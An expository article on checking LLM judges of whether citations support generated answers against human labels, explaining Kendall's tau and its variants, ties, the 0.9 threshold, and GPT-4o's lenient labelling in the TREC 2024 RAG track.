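# Checking LLM judges of claim support against human annotations with Kendall's tau

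## Support, coverage and the human labels used for comparison

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to give the label or score that a human annotator would otherwise give. Such judges often assess long answers written by other language models, checking whether the cited source supports a sentence or whether the answer contains the facts it should. Human annotation is slow and costs money, so researchers usually have people label a sample and then compare the judge's output with theirs. Testing an evaluation method in this way is called meta-evaluation, and the human labels are called the human reference. To compare two rankings of question-answering programs, researchers usually use Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

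Much of the evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly exercise that the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s. As NIST's *TREC Lingo* explains, TREC consists of tracks, each built around one kind of search problem. A track's organisers give every team the same documents and topics, where a topic is one question or information need. The teams send back their systems' output, and TREC calls each submitted set a run. NIST then hires people, called assessors, to label the material. They are usually contractors with a strong background in analysis; *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) mentions retired intelligence analysts. According to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), one track normally takes six contractors two to four weeks.

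### One answer, sentence by sentence

In 2024 TREC opened a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model writes an answer that cites the passages found. One topic was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) includes an answer on this topic, and three sentences from that answer, shortened here, illustrate the procedure.

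| Sentence | First passage cited | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Swift's age has influenced her relationships. | none | no support |
| The 11-year age gap with John Mayer reportedly strained their relationship. | a timeline of her relationships | partial support |
| That relationship inspired the song "Dear John". | a magazine-style timeline | full support |

TREC had teams divide their answers into sentences for scoring and list the passages each sentence cited. Assessors compared a sentence with a cited passage and chose one of three labels. Full support means that the passage backs all the information in the sentence, partial support that it backs some of it, and no support that it backs none. Sentences without a citation were automatically labelled "no support". Teams could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but assessors judged only the first because the budget did not cover reading them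 all.

The LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the same pair of texts and the same three options. The prompt suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement and checking whether the result was accurate. GPT-4o returned a label with no explanation. Each label, whether from a person or a model, is a support decision, meaning a judgment about whether the evidence backs a claim in the answer.

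The human assessor and GPT-4o agreed on the two cited sentences above. Both labeled the Mayer sentence as partially supported, presumably because the passage confirms the age gap but doesn't mention the strain. They disagreed on another sentence on the same topic, which blamed an age difference for Swift's breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal and added that her relationships with people her own age, such as Joe Jonas, went more smoothly. The human chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial. The passage, as Thakur and colleagues print it, covers only Gyllenhaal, so there is some case for the stricter label.

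A claim is a statement in an answer that someone can check against a source, and one sentence can make several. Some studies still treat the whole sentence as one claim and accept the loss of precision. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, drafted the split and human annotators corrected it. A second group of annotators then checked every fact against English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. They had no label for partial support, because Min and colleagues considered it subjective and likely to lower agreement.

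Finer claims require more labour, about $4 per biography in this case, and splitting responses into claims can introduce errors, though this seems to happen rarely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that an LLM had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without context.

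The choice of evidence matters as much as the choice of unit. TREC's assessors compared each sentence with the passage it cited, while the biography annotators compared each fact with Wikipedia, regardless of what the model cited. A sentence supported by Wikipedia but not by its cited passage would therefore count as supported under the biography method but not under TREC's.

### Three ratios

Support decisions feed two different scores, and a third score needs another kind of decision altogether. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that hold up:

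$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims that the evidence supports}}{\text{claims that the answer makes}}$$

Min and colleagues compute this for each biography and average the results, leaving out cases where the model declined to answer. They point out that a model can raise its score by declining often or by writing fewer facts.

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations support:

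$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations support}}{\text{all sentences in the answer}}$$

The measure, citation recall, comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which annotators audited four commercial search engines that write their own answers. It is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, excluding sentences that make no statement about the outside world, such as a question to the user. The average was 51.5%. Liu et al. also measured citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they stand in, which was 74.5%. Both measures are needed because an engine that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high citation recall but very low citation precision.

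Measuring coverage starts with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. TREC calls these facts nuggets, and assessors or language models compile them from relevant documents.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{reference facts that the answer contains}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

A judgment whether the answer contains one fact from the list is a coverage decision.

For the TREC support scores, Thakur and colleagues gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Their worked example is an answer with the same three labels as the Swift sentences: one partly supported, one fully supported, one uncited. Their weighted precision divides by the number of judged citations, which is two:

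$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75$$

Weighted recall, their name for citation recall with these weights, divides by the number of sentences, which is three:

$$\text{weighted citation recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.5$$

The two scores differ only in how they treat uncited sentences. Because the assessors judged one citation per sentence, the scores would have been equal if every sentence had carried a citation. TREC's precision therefore scores only citations and leaves out uncited claims, whereas in the biographies every relevant claim counted.

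It is debatable whether an uncited sentence should be penalized. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee et al., 2024) proposes excluding introductory sentences and sentences that summarize others from the count. The first Swift sentence is arguably introductory, and without it the answer's citation recall would also be 0.75.

None of this depends on what the answer left out. Suppose an assessor had written these four nuggets for the Swift question (the list is invented):

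1. John Mayer was 11 years older than Swift.
2. Jake Gyllenhaal was nine years older than Swift.
3. Gyllenhaal reportedly felt the age difference.
4. Swift and Joe Jonas were the same age when they dated.

The three sentences contain only the first nugget, so coverage is 1/4 = 0.25. The "Dear John" sentence had full support but adds nothing to coverage, because no nugget mentions the song. The Mayer sentence gets full credit despite its partial support, because coverage depends on whether the answer contains the nugget, not on the cited passage. If we add a fourth sentence, without a citation, saying that Swift and Jonas were the same age, coverage doubles to 0.5, weighted precision stays at 0.75, and citation recall drops to 1.5/4 = 0.375.

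Mayfield and colleagues give a fuller example, a machine-written report of 16 sentences on how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* traded places as the highest-grossing film. Their rules exclude 11 sentences from the count, and the other five all have accurate citations, so precision is 1.0. The report contains three of the five nuggets, so coverage is 0.6. It omits the years in which *Avatar* first took the record and later regained it, both of which the requester had asked for.

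Systems can rank differently on precision and coverage. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) scored six language models on both, using an LLM judge and facts extracted from search results. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest coverage of the six (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). It also wrote the longest answers.

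Papers in this literature use the same terms for different things. "Recall" means citation recall in Thakur and colleagues' study and coverage in Jafari and colleagues'. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses "full support", "partial support" and "no support" to label both support and coverage. A sentence has full support if the cited document backs it, while a nugget has full support if the answer fully states it, and the nugget label does not depend on any document. The paper's main coverage score is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully states. In its example about the social impact of sport, an answer that fully states one of three vital nuggets and partly states the other two scores 1/3.

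Assessors can settle a support decision by checking the claim against a text, but a nugget list records what one assessor thought essential. Mayfield and colleagues recommend treating nuggets as opinion, not fact.

### Checking labels and checking rankings

The main argument for LLM judges is that they cost less than human annotators. Min and colleagues used an automatic version of their score on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to label by hand. But a judge's errors affect the scores. *The RAT* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The judge passed most of the real successes but also many failures, so the measured success rates were too high.

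Newer models make fewer errors, and some are too strict while others are too lenient. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two annotators on whether sources supported claims. The judges' agreement ranged from 90.1% to 95.0% with one annotator and from 80.4% to 90.2% with the other. Compared with the second of these annotators, GPT-5.2 was strict, rejecting 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient, accepting 14 claims that the annotator found unsupported and rejecting 6 that the annotator accepted. If each of these judges scored a different product, the difference in scores would partly reflect the difference between the judges.

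Soboroff raises an objection to using language models to write answer keys that would hold even if the models became more accurate. No system scored against an answer key can do better than agree with it perfectly. If a language model writes the key, a system that outperforms the model will lose points where it corrects the model's mistakes. Soboroff discusses relevance judgments (whether a document answers a query), but the argument applies to any label that stands in for the truth.

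Researchers check LLM judges against human labels in two ways. They can compare the labels item by item, usually with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators beyond that expected by chance. They can also rank systems by their average scores, once using the human labels and once using the judge's, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's tau. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports both measures for the same LLM judges.

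Good results on one check do not guarantee good results on the other. Suppose two systems produce 100 sentences each, and humans label 60 of system A's sentences and 50 of system B's as fully supported, and the rest as unsupported. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. One judge changes every "no support" label to "partial support", which counts as 0.5. It gets 90 of the 200 labels wrong but still ranks A first, by 0.8 to 0.75. A second judge makes the same mistake only on B's sentences. It gets 50 labels wrong but ranks B first, by 0.75 to 0.6. The second judge labels more sentences correctly but ranks the systems wrongly, because all its errors raise B's score.

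Averages can hide disagreement in the same way. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which evaluates a chatbot for university policy questions, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored answers from 0 to 2 on how well they stuck to the retrieved text. The averages were almost the same, at 1.667 and 1.632, but kappa was only 0.40.

Information retrieval research has long relied on system rankings being more stable than the relevance labels behind them. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that TREC's rankings of search systems barely changed when different assessors supplied the labels, although the labels differed substantially. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the test on a 2019 TREC collection with two new annotators per topic. The overlap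 between the annotators' judgments was only 0.15, but tau between the system rankings was still 0.897. Some individual systems did considerably worse under the new labels.

Those disagreements were between people, and they were about relevance. A language model can have a consistent bias, which averaging over topics does not remove. The LLM judges in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* placed every search system built on a language model above the reference systems that ranked first under human labels.

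Agreement with human rankings also varies a lot from judge to judge. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five LLM judges rank nine systems and compared the results with rankings from human votes. The votes recorded which answers people preferred, not whether claims were supported. Two judges reached a tau of 0.889, two reached 0.667 and one reached 0.167. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so a judge at 0.667 disagrees with the human ranking on just four more pairs than a judge at 0.889. With so few systems, tau alone could not distinguish a judge with a systematic bias from one with random errors.

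## How Kendall's tau is computed and what it ignores

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall published in 1938, compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they put different systems ahead. With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $C$ of them are concordant and $D$ are discordant, then

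$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Statisticians call this version tau-a, because later versions adjust for ties.

Suppose human annotators and an LLM judge both score five systems on the share of their claims that the evidence supports (the numbers are invented):

| System | Human score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.61 |

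Five systems form ten pairs. The humans rank B above C and the judge ranks C above B, but the other nine pairs have the same order in both columns. Tau is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

The judge is also lenient. Its scores average 0.736, compared with 0.600 for the human scores, and it overrates E, the weakest system, the most. Tau does not detect leniency that preserves the order, and it can rise as the scores get worse. If the judge had given B 0.80 instead of 0.74, B would have moved back ahead of C and tau would have been 1, although 0.80 is further from the human score of 0.70. Tau also cannot show whether system D supports half of its claims or two thirds of them.

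Without ties, tau is a rescaled percentage. If $p$ is the share of pairs that the two rankings order alike, the share they order oppositely is $1 - p$, and

$$\tau = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, interpret $p$ as the probability that a randomly chosen pair has the same order in both rankings. A tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs match, a tau of 0.5 means 75%, and a tau of 0 means 50%, which a random ordering would produce on average.

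$D$ is also the minimum number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. With five systems, each swap lowers tau by 0.2, so tau can be 0.8 or 1 but never 0.9. The drop is the same whether the two neighbours' scores differ by 0.001 or 0.1.

### System-level, per-topic and pooled tau

Researchers can calculate tau before or after averaging over topics, and the results can differ a great deal. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had a language model write nugget lists for the TREC 2024 RAG track and decide which nuggets each answer contained. They compared its scores with those of NIST assessors, who had edited machine-drafted lists and made the coverage decisions themselves. For 45 runs and 36 topics, using the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully states, they got three values of tau:

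| Level | What the two rankings order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | the 45 runs, by their average score over all topics | 0.887 |
| Per-topic | the 45 runs on one topic; the 36 taus are then averaged | 0.490 |
| Pooled | all combinations of run and topic, as separate observations | 0.328 |

System-level tau is usually the highest because errors on single topics partly cancel out. Suppose humans score system A 0.1 higher than system B on each of three topics, and a judge gives the same difference on two topics but reverses it on the third. The per-topic taus are 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.33. The judge's average score over the three topics is still higher for A, so system-level tau is 1.

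Pooled tau mostly compares answers to different questions. If every run answered every topic, there are 1,620 answers and about 1.3 million pairs, and 97% of those pairs involve two different questions. A judge therefore needs to get the relative difficulty of the topics right as well as the order of the systems. Suppose the machine's nugget list for one topic is harder than the assessors' list and lowers every system's score on that topic by the same amount. The systems keep the same order on that topic and on average, but pooled tau may fall because these answers now rank below answers to other questions.

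Averaging can also lower tau. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation. Mapping Evaluation Measures to Interval Scales* (2021) compares precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that are retrieved) in document search. On data from TREC-8 (1999), tau between the two measures was 1 on every topic, but fell to 0.8588 after the scores were averaged over topics.

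For example, two systems each return 100 documents per topic on two topics, one with 10 relevant documents and the other with 100. System A finds 8 relevant documents on the first topic and 30 on the second, while system B finds 5 and 50. On each topic, the system that finds more relevant documents has both higher precision and higher recall. But averaged over the two topics, B has higher precision (0.275 to 0.19) and A has higher recall (0.55 to 0.50), because average recall gives each relevant document found on the first topic ten times as much weight as one found on the second.

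A team using the judge to choose between systems needs system-level agreement, while a team using it to find the questions its system failed on needs per-topic agreement. Pradeep and colleagues write that system-level values like theirs would normally be enough to "validate" a metric, but that the per-topic values are too low for debugging individual answers.

### Ties

Runs often tie on a single topic. The edited nugget lists in that study had about 14 nuggets each, of which eight or nine were vital, so the 45 runs shared only about ten possible scores. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, but it still counts in the denominator of tau-a. Two identical rankings with ties therefore get a tau-a below 1.

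Kendall proposed a correction, tau-b, in 1945. In the notation of Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores and $T_m$ the number tied only in the metric's or judge's scores:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

Tau-b excludes pairs tied in both sets of scores. If the judge in the five-system example had rounded its scores to one decimal place, B and D would have tied at 0.7. There would then be eight concordant pairs, one discordant pair and one tie, so tau-a would be 7/10 = 0.70 and tau-b would be 7/√(9 × 10) = 0.74. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default.

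The choice of tau version depends partly on whether the human scores are treated as the true ranking. Urbano and Marrero, in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that statisticians developed one way of handling ties to measure an observer's accuracy against a true ranking, and another to measure agreement between two observers when no true ranking exists. The two can give very different values. Human support labels could arguably be treated as either a true ranking or one observer's judgments.

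Machine translation researchers have argued about ties for longer, because their yearly evaluation, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), also tests automatic metrics against human scores. From 2010 to 2020, its organisers used versions of tau that left out every pair the humans had tied. Some organisers did not want to penalise a metric for scoring two translations slightly differently when people had scored them equally. Others trusted only pairs with a large gap in the human scores.

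Deutsch and colleagues argue that these reasons no longer hold. Expert translators now score translations by marking errors, so a tie often means that the two translations are equally good. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence had tied human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Metrics differ widely in how often they give ties. Metric-X, which predicts a decimal score, tied 0.7% of these pairs, while a judge that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied 69.6%.

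Their example has six translations with human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives different scores to the translations in six pairs that the humans tied. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics (0.78 and 0.77), and tau-a is higher for the metric with six errors (0.60 versus 0.47).

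Ties can also inflate a metric's average tau-b. If a metric gives every system the same score on a sentence, the denominator of tau-b is zero and tau-b is undefined. Researchers then usually leave that sentence out of the average, so a metric that ties all systems on the hardest sentences can get a higher average. When Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins, its average tau-b rose substantially, but the average covered fewer sentences. Per-topic tau has the same weakness whenever an LLM judge gives all systems the same score on a topic.

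They propose replacing tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the metric orders or ties as the humans do. Pairwise accuracy is always defined, and the two metrics in their example score 0.93 and 0.60. It penalizes metrics that almost never give ties, so they add tie calibration, which treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties.

A metric that tied every pair would be useless, but its pairwise accuracy on the English–German data would be about 53%, because the humans tied that many pairs. Deutsch and colleagues suggest also reporting precision and recall separately for tied and untied pairs, which would make such a metric easier to spot. Some work on LLM judges uses a similar accuracy measure. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as correct when the human reference also has a tie, and reports tau-b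 and Spearman's correlation as well.

### Yes/no labels

Some studies report tau for individual claims that humans and a judge have each labelled as supported or not. Most pairs of claims are then tied, and tau-b turns into a familiar measure of association between labels. Let the four letters stand for numbers of claims:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | $a$ | $b$ |
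| Human: not supported | $c$ | $d$ |

A pair of claims is concordant if one comes from cell $a$ and the other from cell $d$, which gives $ad$ pairs. It is discordant if one comes from $b$ and the other from $c$, which gives $bc$ pairs. The human labels differ in $(a+b)(c+d)$ pairs and the judge's labels differ in $(a+c)(b+d)$ pairs. These products are the two factors under the square root in tau-b, so

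$$\tau_b = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

This is the phi coefficient, which is also what Pearson's correlation gives for labels coded as 0 and 1.

Suppose humans and a judge label 100 claims, with $a = 70$ and 10 claims in each of the other three cells. They agree on 80% of the claims, but tau-b is only 600/1,600 = 0.375. Because most claims are labelled supported, two annotators who labelled at random in the same proportions would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa also corrects for this chance agreement.

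Leniency lowers tau-b here. A judge that accepts all 80 supported claims and 10 of the 20 unsupported ones agrees with the humans on 90% of claims, but its tau-b is 0.67.

### Spearman's rho, Pearson's r and tau-AP

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rho is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks instead of scores. For the original five-system example, rho is 0.90 and $r$ is 0.92, compared with a tau of 0.80. These figures are on different scales, so the larger ones do not mean better agreement. None of the three changes if the judge adds 0.1 to every score, so switching coefficients would not detect leniency.

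Unlike tau, Pearson's $r$ uses the sizes of the gaps between systems, but one extreme system can dominate it. Deutsch and colleagues added one outlier to a noisy set of scores and got an $r$ of 0.99, while tau was 0.82. They recommend reporting $r$ and tau together when the sizes of the differences and the order both matter.

Tau also gives the same weight to errors at the top and bottom of a ranking, although people usually care most about which systems are best. Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate this with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and another 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each ranking has five discordant pairs out of 28, so tau is 0.6429 for both, but only the second method ranks the best system first.

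Their alternative is tau-AP, named after average precision, a score for search results that gives more weight to the top of the list. It compares each system only with the systems ranked above it:

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

Here $C(i)$ is the number of systems above position $i$ in the judge's ranking that also rank above the system at position $i$ in the reference ranking. Position 2 has only one comparison, so an error there loses the whole term, while one error at position 8 loses a seventh of that position's term. For the two rankings above, the formula gives 0.24 for the one with errors at the top and 0.77 for the one with errors at the bottom. If errors are spread evenly over the ranking, tau-AP equals tau on average, so a tau-AP well below tau suggests that the errors are concentrated near the top.

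In real data, tau can also be high overall but low among the best systems. Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the TREC-8 systems using relevance labels only for documents that some system had placed in its top six, and compared that ranking with the one from the full labels. Tau was 0.898 over all systems and 0.909 among the ten worst, but only 0.156 among the ten best.

Tau-AP needs one ranking as the reference, and swapping the two rankings can change its value. The original formula also does not allow for ties. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, handles the top of the ranking differently, by reporting versions of the usual correlations that emphasise whether a judge identifies the best systems.

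### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Many papers treat a tau of about 0.9 as good enough. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, traces this custom to Voorhees, who considered two rankings equivalent if their tau was 0.9 or more and noticeably different if it was less than 0.8. By 2008, according to Yilmaz and colleagues, most authors who used tau aimed for 0.9. *ARES* (2023), a framework that scores RAG systems with language models, extends the custom to automated judges and counts a tau above 0.9 as success.

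The figure comes from Voorhees's comparison of assessors, which had three people's labels for each of 48 TREC-4 topics. Parry and colleagues say that the two additional assessors relabelled up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per topic. Picking one assessor for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, all equally legitimate. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) recounts that, with average precision as the score, tau between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 and averaged 0.938. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on this work, lists similar results for other query sets, measures and types of assessor.

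The reasoning was that if changing the assessor alone lowers tau to about 0.94, a new method with a similar tau changes the ranking no more than a different assessor would. This reasoning applies only to rankings. Voorhees stresses in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that absolute scores change with the assessor and are not meaningful by themselves.

So 0.9 is roughly how well human assessors agreed in one setting, and the level differs in others. *Overview of EIREX 2010* repeats the exercise on another search collection with 5,000 random pairs of answer keys. Mean tau was 0.927 for average precision over the first 100 results, 0.868 for the share of relevant documents in the first ten, and 0.739 for a score that depends only on the position of the first relevant document. In the 2019 TREC collection that Parry and colleagues relabelled, tau between the official ranking and rankings based only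 on the new annotators' labels averaged 0.879, so a strict cutoff at 0.9 would have rejected those human annotators.

Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. They and Ferro both note that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores are spread widely, so a few very weak systems can raise it. Low values of tau are misleading too. Ferro cites an experiment in which labelling retrieved documents as relevant at random still produced a tau of 0.4 to 0.5.

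A tau above 0.9 can also hide a serious error. Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the TREC-7 systems using only the relevant documents that one human-assisted run had found. Their ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official one, but the system it placed first was really the 11th best. Tau-AP was lower, at 0.864.

Comparing a judge's tau with the tau that human assessors reach on the same task is more informative. In the 1999 question-answering track, the official ranking combined the labels of three assessors per question. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports that rankings based on one assessor's labels had an average tau of 0.956 with that official ranking. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports a tau of 0.920 on 41 systems for Qaviar, an early program for scoring answers automatically. This is above the 0.9 threshold, but 41 systems form 820 pairs,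 so without ties a tau of 0.920 means about 33 pairs are in the wrong order, compared with about 18 for a single assessor's tau of 0.956.

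## Ranking experiments on whether sources support answers

The main experiment on whether an LLM judge ranks systems by support in the same order as people comes from the TREC 2024 RAG track. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports its correlations at all three levels. A longer report on the same experiment, from which the Swift example is taken, also lists the scores of every run.

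Teams submitted 146 runs of generated answers, more than NIST could assess. The organisers kept the runs each group had given highest priority, 45 in all. Judging only the first citation of each sentence let them cover more topics.

The assessors worked under two conditions. On 22 topics they labelled from scratch, seeing only the sentence and the passage, and produced 6,742 labels. On 14 other topics they also saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and produced 4,165 labels. Thakur and colleagues call this second condition post-editing.

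| Condition | Measure | System-level tau | Per-topic tau | Pooled tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | weighted precision | 0.884 | 0.596 | 0.470 |
| From scratch | weighted citation recall | 0.892 | 0.644 | 0.539 |
| Post-editing | weighted precision | 0.792 | 0.629 | 0.611 |
| Post-editing | weighted citation recall | 0.822 | 0.695 | 0.671 |

A tau of 0.884 means that GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94% of the pairs of runs in the same order. On a single topic the figure is about 80%, so GPT-4o is much better at comparing systems over 22 questions than at comparing their answers to one. Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges could replace human ones for this task, but they do not report a tau between two sets of human labels. Their results therefore don't show whether a second group of assessors would have agreed with the first more closely than GPT-4o did.

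The two from-scratch tau values at system level match the run scores in Thakur and colleagues' longer report only if one run, webis-manual, is left out. That run has 1.7 sentences per answer in the table of human scores but 14.1 in GPT-4o's table, so most of its human labels are probably missing. Its precision is 0.079 under the human labels, the lowest of any run, but 0.702 under GPT-4o's. Including it would lower tau to roughly 0.835 for precision and 0.877 for citation recall. Leaving out a run with faulty data is reasonable, but the published values then describe 44 runs, not 45.

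The remaining runs range in precision from 0.13 to 0.79 under the human labels, and a wide spread tends to raise tau. Tau for precision is 0.74 among the 20 runs that the human labels rank highest, but only 0.38 among those in places 11 to 20, whose human scores lie within 0.09 of each other. GPT-4o therefore separated good systems from bad ones reliably, but was poor at identifying the better of two similar systems.

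### Where GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed

The table shows each combination of labels as a percentage of all labels in the condition. The first number in each cell is for labelling from scratch and the second is for post-editing.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7 / 15.9 | 15.1 / 8.5 | 5.9 / 6.3 |
| Partial support | 2.8 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 18.7 | 9.8 / 5.4 |
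| Full support | 1.5 / 1.3 | 8.9 / 4.7 | 30.4 / 37.5 |

Exact agreement, the sum of each table's diagonal, is 56% from scratch and 72% with post-editing. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same tables, is 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with post-editing.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors. When the assessors labeled sentences from scratch, GPT-4o gave a higher label than the assessor to 31% of the sentences and a lower one to 13%. With the usual weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, its labels average 0.64 and the assessors' average 0.53.

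Thakur and colleagues observe that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more at the ends of the scale than in the middle, which is true of the raw percentages but less so after adjusting for how often the assessors used each label. GPT-4o matched 75% of the assessors' "full support" labels, 49% of their "partial support" labels and only 39% of their "no support" labels. When GPT-4o assigned "no support", the assessor agreed in 76% of cases. Using it to find unsupported sentences would therefore produce few false alarms but miss most of the sentences the assessors labelled "no support".

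Many of the missed cases were labeled "partial support". Older automatic methods also had trouble with this label. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested seven such methods on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the audit of generative search engines by Liu and colleagues. The best ones distinguished full support from no support fairly well but struggled to tell partial support from either.

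GPT-4o raised precision by between 0.01 and 0.19, excluding webis-manual. If it had raised every run's score by the same amount, tau would have been 1. The assessors' labels gave the run ginger_top_5 a score of 0.367 and the run ICL-mistral 0.267. GPT-4o added 0.05 to the first and 0.19 to the second, which reversed their order.

Leniency matters more when someone wants to know whether a system is good enough. If a team requires a precision of at least 0.7, four runs pass under the assessors' labels and 18 under GPT-4o's, again without webis-manual. The system-level tau of 0.884 does not reflect this difference.

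*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in assessments of search results from the same track, where UMBRELA, an LLM relevance judge, rated more passages as relevant than the human assessors did. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes this inflation as a general tendency of LLM relevance judges and warns that good aggregate results can hide it.

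### Why citation recall gives little extra evidence

The experiment seems to test GPT-4o on two measures, but both come from the same labels. Take an answer with $N$ sentences, of which $M$ have a citation, and let $S$ be the sum of the support weights. Because the judges read one citation per sentence,

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{S}{M}, \qquad \text{weighted citation recall} = \frac{S}{N} = \text{weighted precision} \times \frac{M}{N}$$

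The factor $M/N$ is the share of sentences with a citation. It is 1 for 20 of the 45 runs, so each of those run's two scores are identical under both judges. Those runs form 190 pairs, for which the tau for citation recall counts the same comparisons again.

For the other runs, the factor depends on the answer and not on who judges it, so it moves the human and GPT-4o scores in the same direction. One run, ldilab_gpt_4o, left about a third of its sentences without a citation. Its human score falls from 0.698 on precision to 0.445 on citation recall, and its GPT-4o score falls from 0.791 to 0.514. It drops from 5th place to joint 23rd in the human ranking and from 6th to 24th in GPT-4o's. Uncited sentences score zero automatically, so neither GPT-4o nor an assessor had to read a passage to produce this drop in both rankings.

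A judge that labelled every cited sentence "full support" would give all runs a precision of 1, so tau-b would be undefined. It would still rank the runs on citation recall, by how many of their sentences had a citation, and this ranking could correlate with the human one.

In the experiment, tau is higher for citation recall than for precision at every level and in both conditions, as expected from the shared factor. The recall values are not wrong, since a system that omits citations deserves a lower score, and GPT-4o and the human annotators do agree on the final scores. But precision is a better test of whether GPT-4o can read a passage and decide if it supports a sentence. The from-scratch tau for precision is 0.884 at system level and 0.596 per topic.

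### Did seeing the model's label influence the annotators?

Assessors agreed exactly with GPT-4o 16 percentage points more often when they saw its label. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If assessors anchor on a model's labels, using their labels as the human reference partly tests the model against itself.

The pattern of disagreements fits this explanation. One-step disagreements, such as partial against full support, fell from 37% of labels to 20%. Disagreements between full support and no support hardly changed, at 7.4% and 7.6%. Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors tended to accept GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong.

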